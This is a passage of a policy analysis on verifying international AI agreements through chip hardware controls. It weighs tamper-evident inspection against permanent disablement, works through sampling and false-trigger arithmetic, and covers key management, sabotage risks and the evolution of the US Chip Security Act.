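Permanent disablement stops a chip as soon as someone breaks into it. The alternative is to let the chip keep working and rely on an inspector to find the broken seal, and on a court, a regulator or the other parties to a treaty to punish whoever broke it. Petrie and Aarne accept this alternative for verifying what chips have done, but not for guaranteeing what they will do. Inspection could also start sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access to data centres can often substitute for technical methods that are not ready.

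### The argument, premise by premise

The case for stopping at tamper evidence rests on five premises:

1. Cheating on a scale that matters requires altering many chips.
2. An altered chip carries signs that an inspector will recognise.
3. Inspectors can examine a random sample of all the relevant chips.
4. They find the alterations before the cheat has gained much from them.
5. The penalty is large enough to make cheating a bad bet.

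If all five conditions hold, a covert adversary, who cheats only when discovery is unlikely, will not tamper with the chips. A self-destruct mechanism would then only put honest owners' hardware at risk. The argument does not cover the theft of model weights, because opening one machine may be enough to steal them.

The penalty needed to deter cheating depends on whether discovery comes early enough to deny the cheat the gain. Let *G* be the gain from cheating, *L* the penalty and *p* the chance of discovery. If discovery comes early enough, the cheat expects a loss when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*G*. At *p* = 0.95, a penalty of just over 5% of the gain is enough. If the cheat keeps the gain even when discovered, the condition becomes *pL* > *G*, and the penalty must be just over 105% of the gain, about twenty times as large.

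### How many chips to inspect

Suppose the owner has altered a share *f* of the chips, inspectors examine *n* of them at random, and a seal reveals an alteration with probability *d*. The chance that the inspectors find at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − *fd*)^*n*.

If the owner has altered 1% of the chips and inspectors examine 300 chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, provided the seals reveal every alteration. If the seals reveal only half of alterations, the chance falls to 1 − 0.995^300, or about 78%.

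The formula treats each pick as independent, which is nearly right when the sample is a small part of the fleet. For smaller fleets, *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) gives the exact chance that a sample of *n* items from *N* includes at least one of *k* bad ones: 1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*.

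The table shows how many chips inspectors must examine for a 95% chance of finding an alteration.

| Share of chips altered | If every alteration shows | If half show | If one in ten shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 29,956 |

A mediocre seal is tolerable, because halving its reliability only doubles the number of inspections needed. A cheat who needs few chips is a bigger problem. An owner of a million chips who needs 1,000 has to alter only 0.1% of them, and 300 inspections would have only a 26% chance of finding an altered chip.

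Inspection on the necessary scale has a precedent in nuclear verification. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) assumes a deliberately high total of 2.5 billion chips worldwide and a violation that needs 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. Inspectors would then have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of detecting the violation. The paper estimates that IAEA inspectors already examine about 140,000 items a year when they take inventory at nuclear facilities.

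An owner might try to cheat with fewer chips over a longer period. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early proposal for sampling chips to find traces of forbidden training runs, accounts for this by counting rounds of inspection as well as chips. If the owner alters half as many chips but needs them for twice as long, inspectors get two rounds instead of one. If 0.5% of chips are altered, examining 600 over the two rounds still gives a 95% chance of detection, so the owner is no less likely to be caught.

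All these figures assume that inspectors choose chips at random, that the owner can neither predict nor influence the choice, and that inspectors get full access to the chips they choose. If the owner cannot produce a chosen chip, inspectors should count it as altered. The figures also assume that no chips are hidden. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, therefore call for a registry of chips and their owners. They would also send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, so that an owner cannot report a chip as broken and keep using it.

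The 78% figure also assumes that each altered chip escapes notice independently of the others. Suppose instead there is a 50% chance that the owner has a method inspectors never notice, and uses it on every chip it alters. The chance of detection is then 0.5 × 0.95, or about 48%. Extra inspections cannot raise it above 50%, because the method would defeat all of them, as a shared flaw defeats every layer that has it.

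### What studies of seals found

Research on seals suggests that a shared flaw is the more realistic assumption. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States spent years trying to defeat seals, which means getting past them without leaving signs that the usual inspection would catch. Johnston and Garcia, in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, reported that the team had defeated all 94 designs it studied, and that one practised person needed 4.3 minutes on average. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, reported the same result for 198 more seals.

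*Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) reports that Johnston's team had closely studied 244 seal designs, including 46 in use for nuclear safeguards, and had defeated every one. The median time to defeat a seal was 43 seconds, and each extra dollar spent on a seal added an average of 0.3 seconds. Expensive electronic seals did little better than cheap mechanical ones, partly because inspectors trusted the electronic reader even when the seal showed obvious damage.

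These results show that skilled people can beat the designs, but they don't measure how often inspectors miss tampering in practice. The 50% in the calculations above is therefore an assumption, unsupported by field data. The team ran one small test of inspectors, asking 72 tamper-detection experts to identify food and drug packages that a student had tampered with. The experts did no better than chance, although consumer packaging is much weaker than a safeguards seal.

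Better practice would help a great deal. Johnston estimates that about 60% of the attacks have simple, inexpensive countermeasures, often a change in how people install or check the seal, and that another 30% have more complicated ones. However, Johnston and colleagues found that users almost never made the simple changes. A treaty body would have more reason to make them, but that may not be enough, because the users of the 46 safeguards seals also had more reason.

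The Los Alamos team also built a better kind of seal, which stores a secret and erases it when someone gets in. An intruder then has no damage to hide and must guess the secret, with odds of one in 4.3 billion if it is four bytes long. Inspectors have to report the secret, which also proves that they checked the seal. A flexHEG device would do much the same by wiping its signing key (zeroization). A policy that relies on evidence might therefore still use zeroization and leave out only the step of disabling the chip. An intruder could still avoid detection by getting past the sensor that triggers the erasure.

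Other kinds of evidence can make up for a flaw in the seals. Aarne and Petrie suggest that devices log when they lose power, so that owners have to explain the gaps. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification, three of which rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. If seal inspections have a 48% chance of exposing a cheat and these sources have an independent 50% chance, the two together have a 74% chance. The layers that rely on people also need the least new technology, though how well they work depends on how many staff know about the cheating and how loyal those staff are.

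### When a state expels the inspectors

In December 2002, North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras from its Yongbyon nuclear site and expelled the inspectors. The other parties knew about the breach at once, but this did not prevent North Korea from testing a nuclear weapon less than four years later.

An AI treaty could define expelling inspectors as a violation in itself. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors already treat a refusal to cooperate as a likely sign of cheating. The treaty definition would remove any doubt about whether to respond, but the state would still have its chips.

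Disablement helps here only if the chips were already restricted. A chip that only reports its work will run just as well after the inspectors leave, so the state has no reason to open the enclosure and trigger the tamper response. If the chip needs a licence, the other parties can refuse to renew it, and the state must then break in to keep using the chip. In the earlier example, a state with a million chips would lose 700,000 of them by breaking in, and could use the rest only after a delay.

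### When nobody knows where the chips are

Inspectors cannot sample a smuggled chip, so any signs of tampering on its enclosure are useless as evidence. A government might also divert chips to a secret data centre and report them lost. Aarne and Petrie observe that this excuse is plausible only if some chips really do go missing. If owners of a million chips ordinarily lost 1% of them, a government could divert several thousand and hide them among the genuine losses.

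Searching for hidden chips takes far more work than checking registered ones. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers a secret training run of 10²⁵ operations spread over many sites, each with 16 chips. For a 95% chance of finding at least one site within two years, inspectors would need to make 24,112 visits a year, or 48,224 if each visit had only a 50% chance of finding chips that were there. The US workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year. For a run of 10²⁷ operations with 2,048 chips at each site, the figures fall to 77 and 153 visits a year. Inspectors could therefore find the largest projects but would struggle to find small, scattered ones.

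An expiring licence works without a search, because the authority can decline to renew it for any chip reported missing. Aarne and Petrie suggest this as a way to restore trust when chips have really gone missing. Disablement then protects the licence check from a smuggler who opens the chip to bypass it. This protection adds more for missing chips than for chips in a known data centre, because no inspector will see the damage from opening a missing chip. Disablement does nothing about older chips that never needed a licence.

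### When the harm comes before the next visit

A cluster of 10,000 chips running at the speed assumed for the licence calculations needs about 29 days to perform 10²⁵ operations. If inspections were three months apart, the cluster could finish three such runs between them.

Spreading the same number of checks over the period would catch many cheats earlier. Suppose inspectors check 25 chips every week for 12 weeks, instead of 300 at once. If 1% of the chips are altered and the seals are perfect, the inspectors have a 53% chance of finding an altered chip by the end of the third week, and still have a 95% chance by the end of the twelfth.

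Constant monitoring would be faster still. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, expects that this will require some combination of cameras, on-chip mechanisms and on-site inspectors. It notes that the IAEA increasingly supplements its visits with round-the-clock surveillance, and that American meat producers may not slaughter animals unless government inspectors are present.

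If verification is nearly continuous, a cheating state must act before the others react. Aarne and Petrie estimate that it might have only hours to do something decisive, and in April 2025 they considered it implausible that a state could do so. The case for inspection in a treaty depends heavily on this judgement, which may become less reliable over time because developers need less and less computation to reach a given capability. If a few hours were enough for a decisive act, only a restriction built into the chip would work in time, and disablement would help to protect that restriction.

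Even constant monitoring may be too slow against a thief who wants model weights, so the device would still have to erase its keys.

### When the breach is open and other penalties work

Some offenders break the rules openly but still have a lot to lose. If a company cuts the seals in its own data centre, a regulator can fine it, prosecute its managers or have the power cut off. If suppliers stop selling to a state that buys its chips abroad, the chips it already has will fall behind the frontier within a few years. Baker and colleagues list other penalties, from economic sanctions and the withdrawal of security guarantees to cyber or military attack. They would respond to ambiguous evidence by requesting clarification first, then escalating gradually. Destroying the chips would add little to penalties that already deter the offender, and would make it harder to restore the agreement if the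 offender backed down.

Aarne and Petrie go further and argue that agreements based on evidence may be more stable than those that build the rules into the chips. If one state abandons an evidence-based agreement, its rival's chips are unrestricted too, and the rival can respond at once. With built-in rules, a state that secretly found a way to unlock its whole fleet could race ahead while its rival's chips were still locked. A destructive response would make this worse, because the rival could ruin its own chips trying to unlock them.

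Their model compares keeping the agreement, which has a value of 1, with breaking it first. Let *w* be the value of winning the resulting AI race, *r* the risk that the race ends in catastrophe, and *q* the first defector's chance of winning if it does not. Losing counts as zero, as does catastrophe. Breaking the agreement does not pay if

*w*(1 − *r*)*q* < 1.

With *w* = 1.5 and *r* = 0.1, the agreement holds as long as *q* is below 74%. Quick detection should keep *q* close to 50%, because neither side gets much of a head start. But if a state values winning at 2, the limit falls to 56%, so even a small head start could make cheating worthwhile. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge this sensitivity. They also warn that the unrestricted chips that allow a quick response could lead to a sudden and dangerous race if an agreement collapses.

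Penalties other than destroying chips work only on an offender that cares about them, and Aarne and Petrie concede that the most malicious actors are the least likely to respond to sanctions. Inspection backed by ordinary penalties is probably enough against a company or state that depends on imported chips. A government that expects AI to decide a war may accept any sanction to keep its chips running, but it could not ignore the loss of most of them.

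## False triggers, outages and sabotage

Permanent disablement deters a cheating government because nobody can undo it, which also gives honest owners reason to fear it. A faulty sensor could destroy their chips, and so could a saboteur who learned how to trigger the response.

### How many sensors must agree

Suppose each accelerator has five tamper sensors, any one of which can disable it, and each sensor raises a false alarm once in 10,000 years of operation. A single chip would then suffer a false trigger about once in 2,000 years. That sounds negligible, but an owner of 100,000 chips would lose

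100,000 × 5 / 10,000 = 50 chips a year.

If a replacement costs $40,000 to buy and install, the losses come to $2 million a year. The error rate is an assumption, because nobody has published one for an accelerator's enclosure. Petrie and Aarne list infrequent false positives among their design goals but do not set a figure.

Requiring two sensors to agree nearly eliminates these losses. Five sensors form ten pairs, and the chance that both sensors in a given pair err in the same year is (1/10,000)², or one in 100 million. The expected loss is then

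100,000 × 10 × (1/10,000)² = 0.01 chips a year,

or one chip a century. This counts two alarms as agreeing even if they come months apart. If they had to come within the same minute, the figure would be far lower still.

The owner pays for this with slightly weaker detection. If each sensor catches 90% of attacks, independently of the others, at least one of the five catches 99.999%. At least two of them catch

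1 − 0.1⁵ − 5 × 0.9 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 99.95%.

| Sensors that must agree | Chips lost to false triggers each year | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 50 | 99.999% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.01 | 99.95% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.000001 | 99.14% |

Requiring two sensors to trigger is the best choice here. Requiring a third prevents almost no additional false triggers and lets through nearly nineteen times as many attacks. Moving from one required sensor to two helps a skilled attacker more than the percentages suggest, because the attacker then has to silence only four of the five sensors instead of all five. The cross-triggering that O'Gara and colleagues propose would instead make attacks harder but false triggers more common.

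### When a whole hall trips at once

The figure of 0.01 chips a year assumes that sensors err independently, but a common cause could make them err together. Heat sets off a temperature sensor and also changes the resistance of a conductive mesh, so a cooling failure could trigger both alarms in every chip in a hall.

Suppose the 100,000 chips occupy five halls of 20,000, each hall has a severe cooling failure once in 50 years, and each such failure disables every chip in the hall. The expected loss is

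5 × 20,000 / 50 = 2,000 chips a year,

or $80 million. In most years the owner would lose nothing, but about once a decade a single accident would destroy $800 million of hardware and a fifth of the owner's capacity. Even if only one cooling failure in a hundred tripped the alarms, the expected loss would be 20 chips a year, which is 2,000 times the figure for independent errors. Other shared causes include a disturbance in the power supply, a faulty firmware update, and batteries from one batch that all run down in the same month.

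A fault of this kind disabled Porsches in Russia in late November 2025. The Moscow Times' *Hundreds of Porsche Owners in Russia Unable to Start Cars* (2025) reports that engines shut down after the cars lost the satellite connection to their factory-installed security module. According to Ynetnews' *Hundreds of Porsches disable themselves in Russia after faulty theft alert*, the system mistook the lost connection for an attempted theft. A dealer suggested that somebody might have caused the fault deliberately, but no evidence has emerged, and Heise's *Porsche in Russia* reports that Porsche denied any involvement. Porsche had suspended its business in Russia in 2022, so local dealers had to look for the cause.

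Some owners restarted their cars by rebooting or disabling the module, and others by disconnecting the battery for up to ten hours. These fixes worked because the lock was reversible and fairly easy to defeat. An accelerator designed to resist attack by a government would be harder for its owner to unlock, and impossible to restart if the response had blown its fuses.

Designers can reduce the risk by requiring two sensors to agree, chosen so that no single accident would set off both. For example, an overheated data hall should not set off both of the sensors used to detect drilling into an enclosure. Designers might also make chips withhold their response when thousands of them raise an alarm at once, since an attacker would rarely open so many together. But an attacker who knew this could overheat the hall first, then open the enclosures while the response was on hold.

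### What one lost chip does to a training run

If a chip is destroyed, its operator has to replace it and may also lose training time. In most large training runs, the accelerators work in step, so when one fails, they all stop and restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the run's progress.

Ordinary hardware already fails often enough to make false triggers a serious problem. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that 419 of the 466 interruptions in Meta's 54-day Llama 3 run were unexpected, and cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fail about every 30 minutes. Failures would be frequent even with very reliable parts. *MCCL* (2026) gives the example of 100,000 network links that each last five years on average, where the first failure would still come in less than half an hour.

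Meta could tolerate the failures at Llama 3's scale. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) notes that automated recovery kept the run training more than 90% of the time, and that ByteDance reached 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs. Larger clusters are harder to keep running. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report newer data from Meta, in which a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs still trained 95–97% of the time. At 100,000 GPUs, however, they expect a failure every 18 minutes, with recovery taking up to 10 of those minutes and leaving only 44% of the time for training. They propose dividing the cluster into groups that each hold a full copy of the model, so that only the group with the failed chip has to restart. This cuts the stall to three minutes and raises effective training time to 80%.

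A failure every 18 minutes is about 29,000 a year, so 50 false triggers would increase the total by less than 0.2%. If a false trigger stalls all 100,000 chips for 10 minutes and erases another 5 minutes of work done since the last checkpoint, the owner loses 25,000 chip-hours. At $2 an hour that is $50,000, more than the cost of the ruined chip. Fifty false triggers would cost $4.5 million a year in all, or 0.15% of the $3 billion that 100,000 chips cost at $30,000 each. The owner can afford scattered false triggers, so the main financial risk is an accident that disables a whole hall.

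Faults that corrupt results without stopping the chip take longer to deal with. Numerical errors interrupted Salpekar and colleagues' 32,000-GPU job 37 times, and engineers traced them to seven machines. Finding the causes took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 consecutive parameters out of 2 trillion had suddenly jumped to enormous values.

The embedded off-switch could cause faults of the same kind, because its security blocks work by spoiling a chip's results. If each of 10,000 blocks wrongly withheld its operation once in 10 million years, a chip would have one such fault every 1,000 years, and a fleet of 100,000 chips would have about 100 a year. Voting would not help, because each block controls a different operation and any one of them can spoil the result. Petrie expects that the methods chip designers use to test other reused circuits will limit the risk of flawed blocks.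 The blocks should report when they withhold an operation, so that engineers don't spend days looking for a broken memory cell.

### Services, repairs and the price of the hardware

An interrupted training run can resume from a checkpoint, but an interruption to a live service affects its users immediately. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes the Chip Security Act, warns that attackers could exploit a kill switch to disable chips used in health care or critical infrastructure. It says this could endanger lives if the systems that depend on those chips lack a proper way to shut down safely or switch to a backup.

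A failure at the licensing authority could stop a main site and its backup together, whereas ordinary failures seldom hit two data centres in the same hour. Careful operators should already have a backup because chips fail, but a hospital that relies on licensed chips would need one that runs on unrestricted hardware or gets its licences from somewhere else.

Sealed enclosures also make repairs harder. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a report from IBM that hardware in its AI clusters fails at a rate of 2–5% a month and that many of the failures need repair by the vendor. If that rate applied to each of the 18 server trays in NVIDIA's 72-GPU rack, between four and eight trays would fail within a year. An owner who could never open the rack would lose capacity quickly, although some of these failures would not require opening it.

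The owner could install spares, as Petrie and Aarne suggest, but would need many. If only 5% of accelerators fail each year, almost 19% will have failed after four years. To still have full capacity then, the owner would have to install about 23% more accelerators at the start.

That is more than the control's supporters expect owners to accept. Petrie and Aarne set rough limits of 1–2% of the chip's price in ordinary circumstances, 5% under regulation and 20% for a control with high-level political support. For a $30,000 chip, these limits come to $300–600, $1,500 and $6,000. The sensors, battery and monitoring processor might cost less than $1,500, but four years of spares would cost more than $6,000.

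Letting technicians open the enclosure would cost much less. They could work in front of inspectors, or first send the device a signed command that suspends the tamper response. But anyone who stole the key for that command could open any enclosure without triggering the response. Replacing a broken chip also raises a security problem, and O'Gara and colleagues leave open how to update a list of approved chips securely. This problem matters most for controls that allow a chip to communicate only with a fixed set of others.

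### Why shutdown is easier than unauthorised use

Layered controls force an attacker to defeat every layer to use a chip without permission, but they also let a saboteur stop the chip by tripping any one layer. If a chip refuses to run without a current licence, signed firmware and an intact enclosure, a saboteur can shut it down by blocking the licence, corrupting the firmware or piercing the enclosure.

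In the earlier comparison of layers and routes, with three independent layers and a 0.1 chance of success against each, an attacker has a 0.001 chance of using the chip without permission, while a saboteur has a 0.271 chance of shutting it down. A fourth layer would lower the attacker's chance to 0.0001 and raise the saboteur's to 0.344. Mixing four types of security block protects against an attacker who can defeat only one type, but a saboteur who can make one type fail can still shut down the chip.

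In March 2026, attackers misused a legitimate control to disrupt Stryker, an American medical technology company. A source told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that they appeared to have used Microsoft Intune, a service for managing staff computers and phones, to send a remote-wipe command to every connected device. MedTech Dive reports that ordering, shipping and manufacturing were down for weeks, and that operations did not recover until the first week of April. Passwords and encryption could not protect the devices, because the command came through a channel the devices were set up to accept. Stryker kept its full-year sales forecast, which would have been much harder if the command had destroyed the hardware.

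A week after the attack, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) urged organisations to require a second administrator's approval for sensitive actions such as wiping devices. The same rule would suit any command that shuts down a chip, because sabotage would then need the help of both approvers. Requiring two approvals for a licence that a chip needs to keep running would instead make sabotage easier, since either approver could cause a shutdown by refusing.

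### Keys that someone steals, loses or withholds

What a thief can do with a stolen key depends on what the key signs. In the licence exchange described earlier, the authoriser's key can only grant permission, so a thief could use it to unlock chips but not to stop them. A stolen firmware key is more dangerous to owners, because the thief could sign an update that prevents the chip from starting. Petrie warns that destroying every copy of a licence key would also be sabotage, because the chips could never renew their licences.

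Dividing the authority among several key-holders protects against theft but can make loss more likely. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* describes such a loss in the 2025 election of the International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members are professional cryptographers. Three trustees each held part of the key for decrypting the votes, and the system needed all three parts so that no two trustees could collude. One trustee lost his part, and the association had to void the election. It then changed the rule so that any two of the three parts would be enough.

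If any *k* of *n* key holders can sign together, a thief must obtain *k* keys to sign, while *n* − *k* + 1 losses or refusals will stop all signing. Suppose each holder has a 1% chance each year of having their key stolen and a 1% chance of losing it, independently of the others.

| Signatures needed | Chance that a thief can sign | Chance that nobody can sign | Refusals that stop all signing |
|---|---|---|---|
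| 1 of 3 | 2.97% | 0.0001% | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0001% | 2.97% | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.001% | 3 |

Both risks are about thirty times lower with a three-of-five scheme than with a two-of-three scheme, so adding holders can reduce both if the threshold stays in the middle. This advantage again depends on the holders failing independently. If all five keep their keys in the same model of security module, one flaw might expose or erase all the keys.

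Petrie also recommends encrypted backups in several locations. They are essential if the keys sit in modules that erase their contents after a tamper alarm, because otherwise a false alarm at the authority could disable the chips. But each backup is another thing to steal, so it should hold only one holder's share of the key.

Using separate keys for different batches of chips limits the damage from any one theft or loss. With 20 batches of 5,000 chips, a lost key would disable 5,000 chips instead of 100,000, though separate keys bring little benefit if one vault holds all 20. The average loss stays the same. If each key has a 1% chance of being lost in a year, the expected loss is 1,000 chips either way, and the chance of losing at least one key rises from 1% to about 18%. Separate keys are still worth using, because an owner can survive the loss of 5,000 chips much more easily than the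 loss of them all.

A key-holder could also refuse to sign. In the treaty arrangement Aarne and Petrie describe, every major state must approve each firmware update, and a chip locks down if its current version expires before a new one arrives. A state could use the approaching deadline to extract concessions from the others. In the worst case they describe, a state secretly learns to unlock its own chips and then refuses to sign, so that only its rivals' chips stop working. Ansari considers this kind of leverage a bigger obstacle to remote disablement than any technical problem.

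Aarne and Petrie's remedy is to let a smaller number of states extend the life of the current firmware. If one signature is enough, no state can gain leverage over the others by refusing to sign, but a state could agree to stricter rules in public while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. If two of three signatures are needed, two states could work together against the third. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the signing devices could number each approval and be designed not to issue two that conflict, though the details still need research.

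One proposal for operating licences is to accept a signature from any one of several major states, so that a chip would stop only if all of them refused (first row of the table). This gives owners strong protection against shutdown. It could work against smugglers and terrorists, but it would not enforce a treaty among the states that hold the keys, because each could always license its own chips.

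Longer licences leave more time to recover from a lost key or a refusal, as they do in an outage. They also help when the attack is on the network. O'Gara and colleagues warn that attackers could disable the servers that check chips' locations by flooding them with traffic. Slowing an honest owner's connection could do similar damage, because a late answer makes a chip look farther away. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators assume a chip is in a forbidden location if they can't rule it out. A chip should therefore be able to fail several checks before it loses permission.

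None of these measures protects against a false tamper alarm, because the enclosure responds to its own sensors and a valid licence does not restore a blown fuse.

### Planted flaws and provoked alarms

A supplier could sabotage the control itself, for example by adding a hidden condition that makes the chip refuse valid licences. Aarne and Petrie cite suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened an encryption standard, Dual_EC_DRBG. They expect such flaws to be even harder to spot in physical defences, where the science is less established. They recommend that rival states design the enclosure together and justify each choice to one another, because a choice with a hidden purpose would be hard to justify.

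If rivals cannot work together that closely, each bloc could supply its own monitoring processor, and the device would lock down whenever the two disagreed. As mentioned earlier, one compromised processor could then sabotage the chip, and an accidental fault could have the same effect. Aarne and Petrie also consider having each bloc build the enclosures for the other's chips, since each would want a barrier that the other could not defeat. They reject having each bloc build the other's monitoring processors, because a bloc could use a deliberate flaw in the licence mechanism to restrict its rival's chips. The same objection applies to an enclosure that can destroy the chip inside it, since its maker could plant a trigger there too.

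Provoking the tamper response takes much less skill than defeating it. Anyone who can drill into an enclosure around a 72-GPU rack could set off a response that destroys more than $2 million of accelerators. The response adds less risk than that full loss, because an intruder with a drill and a few minutes alone with the rack could do a lot of damage anyway.

Remote saboteurs are the greater danger. Even if the tamper circuits accept no outside commands, a hacker who took over a data centre's cooling system could overheat the hall. Ordinary accelerators would slow down or switch off, and would probably work again once they had cooled. Chips with a badly designed tamper response might destroy themselves, so the operator could lose every chip in the hall rather than face an outage of a few hours.

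### Matching the response to the evidence

The device can reduce the risk that a false trigger destroys the chip by reserving permanent damage for the strongest evidence. If one sensor raises an alarm, the device could erase its keys and stop until a technician has examined it and installed new ones. It would permanently disable the chip only if a second sensor also raised an alarm, and only if at least one of the two had detected something that heat or a power cut could not cause, such as a break in the mesh wire.

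In the opening example, the fleet would still have 50 single-sensor alarms a year. At $2,000 per technician visit, these alarms would cost $100,000 instead of $2 million, not counting lost training time. The device would still erase its keys in 99.999% of attacks. It would disable the chip in at most 99.95% of attacks, and in fewer if many attacks left the mesh intact.

Slowing the chip is a milder response when the evidence concerns how the chip is used rather than its enclosure. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* argues that a full shutdown also stops harmless work and creates a single point of failure, and proposes restricting the chip's access to its own fast memory instead. In simulations of the A100, an older NVIDIA GPU, shrinking one cache to an eighth of its size cut prompt processing speed by 80%, and making the same cache respond more slowly cut the speed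 of generating the answer by the same amount. The changes took effect in well under a millisecond and needed very little extra circuitry. The paper assumes that nobody can alter the chip, so the method would suit a company under investigation better than a state with a laboratory.

Slowing a chip by mistake could be worse than stopping it. When accelerators work in step, they all wait for the slowest, so one chip running at a fifth of its normal speed could hold back 100,000 others until engineers found it. A stopped chip is easier to notice. When Meta's engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 failures that made training jobs hang, their diagnostic tool identified the faulty server in 97.8% of cases. A slowed chip should therefore immediately notify its owner, who can then remove it from the job.

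A graduated response also gives a real attacker more chances. If only one sensor detects the intrusion, the attacker still has an undamaged chip and can take as long as necessary to restart it. That is acceptable in a data centre that inspectors visit, because they will find the stopped chip and ask what happened. The risk is much greater when a state has expelled the inspectors, which is when permanent disablement matters most.

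## What lawmakers and manufacturers have accepted

Lawmakers and chipmakers have so far accepted ways of finding an exported AI chip, but not ways of disabling one. The US Congress is close to passing a bill that would require companies to track the chips they export. Its drafters dropped a study of how to change the way smuggled chips work, and added a clause about "kill switches", the usual name in this debate for disabling chips remotely. NVIDIA offers customers tracking software but refuses to build a kill switch.

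### Why foreign buyers might object

Soon after CNAS and RAND proposed operating licences in January 2024, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, urged policymakers to reject both plans. He argued that the mechanisms would make American chips less competitive and offer customers nothing of value. He also argued that buyers at home and abroad would worry that the US government could shut down their computing clusters at any time.

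US officials already feared that China might remotely disable connected cars on American roads or cranes in American ports. Castro argued that they would be outraged if a foreign government put such controls in products used in the United States, and expected even close allies to resent such controls in American chips.

The United States has since acted on its distrust of foreign hardware. A rule from early 2025 keeps most Chinese carmakers out of the US market because their cars might send drivers' data to China. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the defence bill now before Congress would ban Chinese vehicles until at least 2042.

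Castro's argument about cost is weaker. Castro gave no figures, and the firmware licence that Petrie proposed the same year would need no new hardware. Lost sales also depend on whether buyers have alternatives. Americans who can't buy a Chinese car can choose from many others, but few companies make accelerators that compete with NVIDIA's.

### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged back doors, or hidden means of access, in the H20. The H20 was a less powerful accelerator that NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator published no technical evidence, but cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and US experts' claims that NVIDIA already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down.

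At the time, the Chip Security Act was less than three months old and far from becoming law, so proposing a control was enough to raise the suspicion that Castro predicted. However, the Chinese government also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, so it had a reason to voice the suspicion whether or not it was sincere.

NVIDIA replied the following week with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which denies that its chips contain any of the three and argues that they never should. NVIDIA points out that its GPUs are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, where a hostile shutdown could be dangerous. But the licensing proposals are mainly about data-centre accelerators, so most of these examples fall outside them.

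NVIDIA also appeals to defence in depth, which it describes as layering safeguards so that no single weakness can "compromise or shut down a system". It considers a kill switch such a weakness. A licence requirement gives saboteurs another way to stop a chip, but the switch need not depend on a single key.

### What the Clipper chip showed

NVIDIA cites the example of the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls. Two government agencies each held half of every chip's key and could combine the halves to let investigators listen in. NVIDIA says that researchers found fundamental flaws in the system and that this back door undermined users' confidence.

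The Clipper chip's best-known flaw harmed the government more than the users. Each chip sent a block of data that investigators needed to identify the right key, and the receiving chip would not work unless the block passed a check. In 1994, Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed that the check was only 16 bits long, so about one random block in 65,536 would pass. A user could try random blocks until one passed, then hold an encrypted conversation that investigators could not decode. The episode is therefore good evidence that owners will find ways around a control they dislike, but weaker evidence that outsiders will take it over.

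The comparison with a kill switch is also imperfect because Clipper let officials read private messages, whereas an operating licence lets its issuer stop a chip but not see what it is computing. In both cases, customers have to trust a central authority that holds secrets affecting every device.

NVIDIA rejects its critics' comparison of chip-level controls to the features that let people find or wipe a lost phone, arguing that those features are optional software that the user controls. The difference is real, but requiring user control would rule out almost any enforceable measure, because a smuggler could turn it off. Like the phone features, a mandatory location check can run as ordinary software and leave the chip working, but the owner cannot refuse it.

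### From changing chips to finding them

As introduced by Representative Bill Huizenga in May 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* covered both finding chips and restricting them. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips and a year to study further mechanisms, including ways to check a chip's workload and to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. Manufacturers would have to build in any mechanisms the Secretary judged appropriate. The bill did not mention kill switches, but this provision might have allowed the Secretary to require them.

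The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. In June, Huizenga offered another version as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). By then the emphasis had moved almost entirely to detecting smuggling.

| | May 2025 text | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification within 180 days | Some way of verifying within a year that smugglers have not diverted the chip |
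| Reports of tampering | Exporters must report credible information | Commerce may require reports |
| Aims of further mechanisms | To prevent, hinder and detect unauthorised use | To detect illegal diversion and improve compliance |
| Methods Commerce must study | Tamper prevention, workload checks, changes to a chip's function, any other suitable method | Tamper prevention, any other suitable method |
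| Mechanisms Commerce finds appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |
| Kill switches | No mention | Nothing in the section directs Commerce to require them |

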